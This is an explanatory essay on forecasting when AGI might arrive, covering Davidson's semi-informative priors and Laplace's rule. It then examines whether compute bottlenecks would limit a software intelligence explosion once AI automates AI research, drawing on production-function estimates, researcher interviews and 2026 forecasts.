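Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when AGI might arrive, based mainly on the fact that researchers have been trying since 1956 without success. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

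He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power devoted to AI, and whether AGI exists yet. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. In his report, a trial is an amount of effort, such as a year of work by the whole field, so each trial contains many of the experiments counted so far.

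### Laplace's rule of succession

The formula for undirected search assumes a known hit rate. When nobody knows the hit rate, each failure is evidence about it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this problem by asking how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

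The same assumptions work for a run of failures. If each trial succeeds with chance $p$, then $n$ trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Averaging $p$ with these probabilities as weights gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is also the share of successes among the $n$ real trials and two imaginary ones, a success and a failure.

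With one trial per year, the field had failed 64 times by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66 and the chance by 2036 was 20 percent. Davidson considers this much too high. The same rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within the first ten years. The ten-year chance also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

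### A lower chance for the first trial

His solution is to add imaginary failures. Let $f$ be the chance that the first trial succeeds. One imaginary success and $1/f - 1$ imaginary failures make the starting chance $f$. After $n$ real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f},$$

and the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1/f - 1}.$$

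Laplace's rule is the case $f = 1/2$. To keep the length of a trial from affecting the forecast, one can first choose the chance of success over a long period, such as 25 percent in a century, and calculate $f$ from that.

Davidson's central value for one-year trials is $f = 1/300$, or 0.33 percent. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27 percent. One more failure lowers it by less than 0.001 percentage points, to 1/371. Halving the 1/370 chance would take 370 more failures. The failures have so little effect because someone who started at 1/300 would have given 70 years without AGI an 81 percent chance.

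| Chance in the first year, $f$ | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2026 | Year by which AGI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 20% | 12% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |

When $f$ is below about 1/100, the forecast depends mostly on $f$ and very little on the number of past failures. Davidson concludes that decades without AGI are a poor reason to expect it to be very far away. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 percent must have believed, before anyone began working on it, that it would probably take many centuries.

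### Where 1 in 300 comes from

A first-trial chance of $1/N$ gives an even chance of success within $N-1$ trials, so setting $f$ means guessing how long such a project usually takes. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists scientific and technical advances and how many years each took. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to the standard model of particle physics by 1970, and from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to the atom bomb in 1945. The listed advances took 78 years on average, which suggests a value of $f$ between 1/100 and 1/50.

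The supplement then lowers the estimate to 1/300 because AGI may be harder than these projects or may require thousands of separate systems, and because the list contains only successes. The list also includes advances that nobody had set as a goal, such as the standard model, which no one in 1895 was trying to write down. The founders of AI announced their aim at the start, and people may be less likely to achieve a goal they set in advance.

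Davidson checks this value against other kinds of project. AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he puts the upper limit for AGI at 1/130. He also considers ten ambitious technologies that people were trying to build in 2020, and argues that values above 1/100 would predict too many successes. He calls these arguments weak and prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

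The report's reviewers suggested other comparisons, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, as well as the time between an idea first appearing and being realized. For flight, the value depends on the starting date. The Wright brothers flew 104 years after Cayley described a fixed-wing aircraft, which suggests a value near 1/100. Counting from the ancient Greeks, as one suggestion did, gives about 1/2000. Davidson says he is not sure what values these comparisons would give if worked out.

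### Counting research effort instead of years

A year in which ten people work on AI should not count as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He takes this from a growth model in which technology $A$ improves at the rate $\delta L A^{\phi}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is a constant and $\phi$, which is below 1, describes how past progress affects later work. Adding up the improvements over time gives

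$$A \propto R^{\,1/(1-\phi)},$$

where $R$ is total researcher-years. Each 1 percent added to $R$ raises the level of technology by the same percentage. He assumes that equal percentage improvements are equally likely to produce AGI.

American research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, and he sets $f$ so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over two decades. A year of 11 percent growth counts as $\ln 1.11 / \ln 1.043 \approx 2.5$ ordinary years. So by 2020 AI had failed about 159 trials instead of 64, and by 2036 it would have another 40 instead of 16:

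$$\frac{40}{159 + 40 + 299} \approx 8\%.$$

Fast growth doubles the forecast, but its effect is limited because it multiplies past failures as well as future trials. Steady growth, however fast, cannot raise the forecast made in 2020 above 16/80, or 20 percent.

### Counting compute

For compute, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop any AI system so far. Davidson starts from the amount of computing a dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude and GPT-3 had taken about $4.6 million to train, so the largest run had grown by almost 18 orders of magnitude. He expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the largest run to cost $100 million in a conservative forecast or $100 billion in an aggressive one. The largest run would then grow by 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude in 16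 years, compared with almost 18 in the previous 64.

He also needs to convert between compute and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. With $f = 1/300$ for a calendar year, the forecast for 2036 is 7 percent assuming conservative spending and 13 percent assuming aggressive spending. Other versions, which use the compute of a human lifetime or the evolution anchor to set $f$, give higher figures. He averages them to 15 percent.

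| Definition of a trial | Low $f$ | Central $f$ | High $f$ | High $f$, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gives each definition a weight of 30 percent in his overall forecast, and gives 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from versions that made AGI by 2020 likely. This gives an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent probability by 2100. In the full Open Philanthropy report, the 2036 probability falls to 4.6 percent if AGI has not arrived by 2025.

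Spending has already passed the conservative forecast. At $2 per GPU-hour, Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 imply that its training run cost roughly $170 million to $790 million. The largest runs now use about a thousand to several thousand times as much compute as GPT-3, so about half of the trials in the aggressive forecast have taken place without producing AGI. If the other half take place by 2036, the 13 percent falls to 5 to 7 percent.

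The forecast would be very different if each experiment counted as one trial. Suppose the number of experiments doubles each year, as it might at Anthropic. Next year would then have about as many experiments as all past years combined. Once past failures greatly outnumbered $1/f$, the chance of AGI in the next year would be close to 50 percent, and it would stay there even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson therefore rejects such definitions and prefers to define trials as percentage increases.

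### Are the trials alike?

The rule treats trials as exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter and AGI was as likely to come from the work of 1957 as from that of 2027. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic and discusses the objection at length in his reply to two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

In one of his answers, he supposes that AGI needs several independent parts, each with its own run of trials. This makes success very unlikely in the early decades. If the chance of AGI within the first century is held fixed, success must be more likely later, so the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. He concludes that a more realistic model changes the forecast by less than a factor of two.

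But that result depends on not knowing how many parts remain. In another of his calculations, each part starts with Laplace's even chance of success in the first year and has failed for 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20 percent if one part is missing and 0.8 percent if three are, and we can't tell which case we are in by counting years without AGI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking* called the approach useless, because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and its chance of success may be unrelated to that of later trials. Davidson argues that trials are only a convenient way to describe a belief about the total effort AGI will take. One can hold that belief without thinking that anything special happened in 1956, but one still has to justify how it spreads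 probability over different amounts of effort.

Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability for such deep uncertainty, since a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias would both get one half. The imaginary trials partly address this concern. After ten tails in a row, the probability of heads is still one half for the coin known to be fair, but Laplace's rule lowers it to 1/12 for the coin of unknown bias. Davidson can control how easily the estimate changes by varying the number of imaginary successes. With half a success instead of one, each failure counts double, and the central forecast falls from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

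*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Hanson, 2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them. Davidson's published version lists its main inputs in a table in the summary, so readers can at least see which choices matter.

### Near misses and starting dates

The person in isolation learns only whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI could barely recognize a handwritten digit and a year in which agents ran their own training experiments each count as one failure. Davidson excludes such progress on purpose because he wants a starting point to which people can add other evidence. In 2021, he thought the evidence from existing systems should lower the estimated chance of AGI in the next few years.

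The same evidence could now raise the chance. Suppose we would be ten times as likely to see AI systems like today's if AGI will arrive by 2036 as we would if it won't. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then rise from 2.6 percent to 21 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but a modest disagreement about it would change the estimate more than several further decades without AGI would.

The starting date matters less. Davidson chose 1956 because the field's founding is usually dated to that year's Dartmouth workshop. Counting from 1945 gives a 4.1 percent chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2, and counting from 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a brain, gives 4.8. Counting every year since 5000 BC gives 0.2 percent, but this counts ancient years equally even though they brought very little technical progress. When he weights each year by its technical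 or economic progress or by population, the period before 1956 contains only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is about 3 percent.

### If automated researchers do the work

Automated researchers would add researcher-years much faster than people can. Suppose that, from the end of 2026, they raise the research done each year to some multiple of what people alone would do, and that human research keeps growing by 11 percent a year. With $f = 1/300$, Davidson's research-effort rule gives these chances of AGI for the following ten years.

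| Research per year, as a multiple of human research alone | Ordinary years of trials in the next decade | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5% |
| 10 | 70 | 13% |
| 100 | 124 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 179 | 27% |

Each tenfold increase in total research effort adds about 55 trials, because a trial is a fixed percentage increase in that total. A 50% chance of AGI would require total effort to grow about 400-million-fold. These chances are probably much too low for the larger multiples, because the rule doesn't account for the fact that AI systems able to do a thousand times as much research as the whole human field would already have many of the abilities that define AGI.

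The compute definition has the opposite problem. Automated researchers add no trials unless somebody trains a larger model, even if they discover much better algorithms. As future work, Davidson suggested a combined definition in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in a weighted product of labor and compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold increase in labor would add only as many trials as a 32-fold increase in both. Even this may count too many trials if experiments cannot proceed without more chips.

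### Forecasts made in 2026

Experts and forecasters expect AGI much sooner than these rules imply. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, by 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

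The expert figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. With $f = 1/300$, the calendar-year rule gives 6 percent and the research-effort rule 11 percent. Moving from 11 to 40 percent requires evidence about five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it does not. Matching the Metaculus date requires a likelihood ratio of about 30 starting from the research-effort rule, or 60 starting from the calendar-year rule.

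A ratio of five seems easy to defend because AI agents already improve training recipes by themselves, but 30 is harder because the same kind of agent still fails at open-ended research questions, as it did in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

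## Whether the supply of trials limits the speed of AI progress

Under Davidson's research-effort rule, a thousandfold increase in research raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 5 to 27 percent. But a thousand times as many automated researchers might not do a thousand times as much research if they all had to share the same chips. How much more they could do largely determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning a period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware.

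### The bottleneck argument

People who think that a shortage of chips would prevent such an explosion reason roughly as follows:

1. Progress in AI software depends on experiments, because nobody can work out beforehand which ideas will succeed.
2. Useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because results from small models often fail to carry over.
3. Nobody can multiply the supply of compute quickly.
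4. Beyond some point, better thinking cannot replace experiments.

If all this is true, extra researchers speed up progress only until they are making the best possible use of the chips. After that, progress slows because each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

Few people doubt that AI research needs experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a laboratory can use better software almost immediately. The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and whether better thinking can replace experiments.

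The number of informative trials a lab can run depends heavily on how large each one must be. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a trial must use at least 1 percent as much compute as those runs combined to be informative, the rest was enough for about 940 trials. Ten times as much research compute would still be enough for about 940 if the final runs also grew tenfold. If trials a hundred times smaller were still informative, the 2024 compute would be enough for about 94,000.

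### The production formula and its ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula known as the CES production function. Let $L$ be research labor and $K$ experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of today's amount. With equal weights, the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

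The number $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are interchangeable. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LK}$, so progress has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase in labor speeds it up only tenfold. When $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, like bakers and ovens. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

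To find the ceiling, hold compute at $K = 1$ and let labor grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = -0.2$ this is $2^5 = 32$, so the pace could never exceed 32 times today's, no matter how many researchers there were or how clever they were.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
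|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They cited a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that $\sigma$ is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which is close to the $\rho = -0.4$ row. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) puts economists' estimates of $\rho$ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

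The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labor and compute. Davidson weights them equally because laboratories pay a lot for both good researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is a hard limit yet. But if firms spend efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labor, the ceiling at $\rho = -0.2$ falls from 32 to 7.6.

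### Two opposite estimates from laboratory data

Washing machine factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of AI laboratories. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If $\sigma$ is 1, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will double its compute per employee, and compute's share of spending will stay the same. If $\sigma$ is 2.6, it will buy about six times as much compute per employee. If $\sigma$ is 0, research needs the two in a fixed proportion, and the laboratory won't change the mix at all. In symbols,

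$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ their pay and $r$ the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of $\sigma$.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu count 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25. They took headcounts from a business database, chip prices from rental rates, and pay from company accounts where possible, otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

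They fitted two versions. In the simpler one, labor combines with total experiment compute. In the other, labor combines with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is experiment compute divided by the compute of the laboratory's training runs.

| Estimate of $\sigma$ | Labor and total experiment compute | Labor and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
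| DeepMind alone | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of substitution of 2.58 would make labor and compute strong substitutes, so a large automated workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

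Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while their main result is above 1. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325. It is only about one standard error below 1, so the data cannot exclude the case with no ceiling.

The estimates near zero are weaker than they look. Laboratories rarely publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. Any constant fraction, not just one third, keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same throughout the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, as part of the dependent variable. The two cancel, which leaves only headcount. A $\sigma$ near zero therefore means little more than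 that headcount did not follow relative prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the fraction has changed over time.

They also show why it matters which version is right. In their model, the quality of algorithms $A$ improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $F$ is the production formula and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and $\lambda$, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, so $L$ grows with $A$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which is possible on existing evidence. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $F$ has a ceiling and the condition becomes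 $\phi > 1$. But if $\phi$ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused this acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The condition changes again if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments and twice as many researchers. Both inputs then grow with $A$, and $F$ grows with them whatever $\sigma$ is, so $\phi + \lambda > 1$ is enough. But if every experiment has to use 1 percent as many chips as a frontier run, an efficiency gain benefits the experiments and the frontier run equally and doesn't let the laboratory run more experiments.

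### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks $\rho$ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all the estimates for other industries. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

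Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because factories find new ways of working that suit their mix of workers and machines. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could do the same in days or weeks. The comparison is imperfect, because a factory can also buy different machines over the years, while a software explosion is limited to the chips it starts with.

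Davidson argues that laboratories need experiments rather than compute itself, and that experiments take less compute as algorithms improve. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer of these over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

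Barnett's list of ideas somewhat supports this. The compute used in the papers on his list grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year for training runs. At those rates, the compute used in published experiments falls by a factor of roughly 25 to 120 relative to training runs every seven years. The comparison leaves out the larger unpublished runs in which laboratories check an idea before using it, and those may have grown faster.

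Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited skilled labor could shrink its experiments, stop the bad ones early, speed up every part of its software, and think much harder about which ideas to test. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, so a skeptic could still accept a low ceiling. Several routes to better AI, such as better software around a finished model or better training data, also use little experiment compute, and only one of them would have to avoid the bottleneck for progress to be fast.

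A commenter on his post pointed out a problem with the formula. Experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by three or four. If the two inputs have equal weight today and $\rho$ is −0.4, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up research by only about 1 percent. That is hard to believe, since a few people's ideas changed the field in that period. Davidson agreed that this is evidence against low values of $\rho$ in the simple version of the formula. The evidence is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute, because that number has changed much less.

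He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that an explosion would happen despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year and without more hardware. He also said that values of $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows a sizable gap with only a thousand times the labor, when the pace is 32 times today's at $\rho = 0$ and 10 times at −0.2.

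### What researchers expect

Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, published *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* in 2025. The paper reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and each working 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

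Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Their estimates of the effect varied greatly.

| Researcher | Overall speed of progress | Gain if experiments had no bugs | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times over 3 years, 3 times over 30 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times over 5 years | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from removing bugs |
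| 3 | 20 times over 60 years | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times over 3 years, about 3 times over 10 | 2 to 5 times | Very large |
| 5 | 3 times over 3 years, 5 to 10 times over 10 | 5% | 15 to 20% |

The periods are the amounts of ordinary progress that the researchers had to imagine speeding up, so researcher 3 expected 60 years of ordinary progress to happen in three years.

These answers imply rough values of $\rho$. With 900 times the labor and equal weights, a twofold speed-up corresponds to $\rho = -1$ and a 20-fold one to about −0.07, so the answers cover nearly the whole disputed range. The median answer for the shortest period each researcher considered is 3.3 times, which corresponds to about −0.56. However, part of ordinary progress comes from new chips, which the scenario doesn't speed up. If that part is half, software progress would have to be 5.7 times faster to make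 total progress 3.3 times faster, and $\rho$ would be about −0.35. That is still below Davidson's range, although the answers from researchers 3 and 4 fit it.

The two optimists and the others disagreed mainly about how much better experiments could be. One researcher said that good researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone can, since noisy results limit what there is to learn. Another suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which case a better-informed workforce could run more of the few that matter most. One researcher warned that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human ratings of its answers might not help a model as small as GPT-2.

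Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five were also guessing about a world without today's agents. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), the fuller account of his eight interviews, gives the bottleneck argument less support, because the three participants who saw compute as an obstacle were thinking mainly of the compute that the agents themselves would use.

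### Slow corporations

The commenter who pointed to the growth of compute since 2012 also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips and money, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people. The best of them is only as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose employees were ten times faster than people, and all as good as OpenAI's best, should be perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, since it would be strange if the benefits of speed and skill ran out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower.

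Under the production formula, a skeptic who expects much faster staff to speed up progress only a little must also expect much slower staff to slow it down a lot. At $\rho = -1$, staff who are ten times faster raise the pace by a factor of only 1.8, while staff who are ten times slower reduce it by a factor of 5.5. At $\rho = 0$, the factor is 3.2 in both directions.

Davidson answered on the skeptic's behalf that the aliens could not write code fast enough to keep their chips busy, so they would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more chips, which in this argument shows that their company is already near the point where chips are the limit. Davidson was ultimately unconvinced, because he thought the aliens could still use extra chips, for instance to run automated searches over network designs or every experiment at full size. Evolution is an extreme case, since it succeeded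 with a great deal of computation and no thought.

The skeptic can also answer without appealing to coincidence. Laboratories have good reason to keep buying chips until another dollar spent on chips helps about as much as another dollar spent on staff. A company that does this will find both scarce, however fast its employees work. If the aliens could sell their spare chips and hire more aliens, they too would end up near the point where both inputs matter. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that labor matters today, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if labor increased a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed fixed.

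### Research taste as a substitute for trials

Adding researchers with the same judgment would mostly produce more proposed experiments than the chips could run. Labor can replace trials mainly through better judgment, or research taste, which would get more out of each experiment.

Davidson reports that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, surveyed eight AI researchers. They asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. The question covers all of a researcher's skills, including coding, so the speedup from better research taste alone would be smaller.

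If $\rho = 0$ in the formula, a laboratory with the same staff would need 36 times as much compute to go six times faster. If its compute grew 3.9-fold a year, as it would if spending tripled annually, this would take about two and a half years. So having excellent researchers instead of ordinary ones may speed up research as much as a large increase in compute.

The survey can also be used to estimate roughly how much taste would have to improve to cause an explosion. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the best of a thousand employees is 3.2 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation speeds up progress by the same percentage, a sixfold total speedup means 74 percent per standard deviation. To progress a hundred times faster than with median staff, a company would then need staff about five standard deviations better than the best of the thousand. Nobody knows whether the percentage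 would hold that far outside the human range.

AI systems are beginning to compete with people on this skill. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. If the quality of both sets of choices follows bell curves of the same width, 64 percent means that Claude's average choice was about half a standard deviation better. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and the comparison covers single decisions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested went wrong in long projects, where they gave up on ideas too early.

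Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher who commented on Davidson's post, objected that taste comes from experiments. An AI system could become fast, and perhaps better at learning from each result, without much new data. But knowing which ideas are promising requires experience of the field, and this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. A system that learned its taste from old papers would start somewhat behind the frontier and could catch up only by seeing new results. On this view, research always depends on how many experiments people or AI systems can run, multiplied by how much they learn from each.

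Davidson replied that AI systems can pool their experience. If the field needs a thousand experiments to make one advance, a human expert might see ten of them up close, while an AI system could learn from all of them. He expected AI researchers to gain more relevant experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime. Sourbut pointed out that people in the same laboratory also learn from each other's experiments, though less completely.

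The two agreed about most of the mechanism but differed about the size of the effects. If they are right about the mechanism, taste can make a fixed supply of trials considerably more valuable, but a laboratory cannot build up taste separately and then do without the trials. Pooling gives AI systems a large advantage at the start, but once they learn everything there is to learn from each experiment, their taste can improve only as fast as new results arrive.

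### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, avoid estimating $\rho$. They ask how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research is at present. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without more chips or people, if

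$$R \times e \times S > 1.$$

The return to research, $R$, is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The second factor, $e$, is the proportional increase in research effort when the index rises by one point. The last, $S$, is the number of points the index gains when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5.

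So $e$ must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent. Each additional point on the index requires about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. If a point raises research productivity by more than that, the next point can take less time than the last.

For comparison, the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity grew by a factor of $4^{1/16} = 1.09$ per point, or 9 percent. Growth of 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

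Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. These figures also describe tasks that people do, but research includes experiments that faster engineers do not shorten. If labor has half the weight and $\rho$ is 0, a fourfold gain in labor only doubles research effort, or 4 percent per point.

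However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple each year, the threshold rises to 42 percent at the lower rate and falls to 7 percent at the higher one, which is below the estimated 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

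Experiment compute is one of the inputs to research effort in the calculation, so any present shortage of chips already lowers $e$. Checking the condition today therefore doesn't require knowing $\rho$, but predicting what happens next does. With equal weights on labor and compute, 1 percent more labor speeds up research by 0.5 percent today. After labor has grown a hundredfold on the same chips, another 1 percent still adds 0.5 percent if $\rho$ is 0, but only 0.28 percent if $\rho$ is −0.2 and 0.09 percent if it is −0.5. If $\rho$ is negative, a laboratory that had just crossed the threshold could fall back below it after a burst of fast progress.

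### Two other forecasts from autumn 2026

Chan and colleagues are 22 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands companies now employ. They also cite estimates that each doubling of research effort produces between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. If that continued, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

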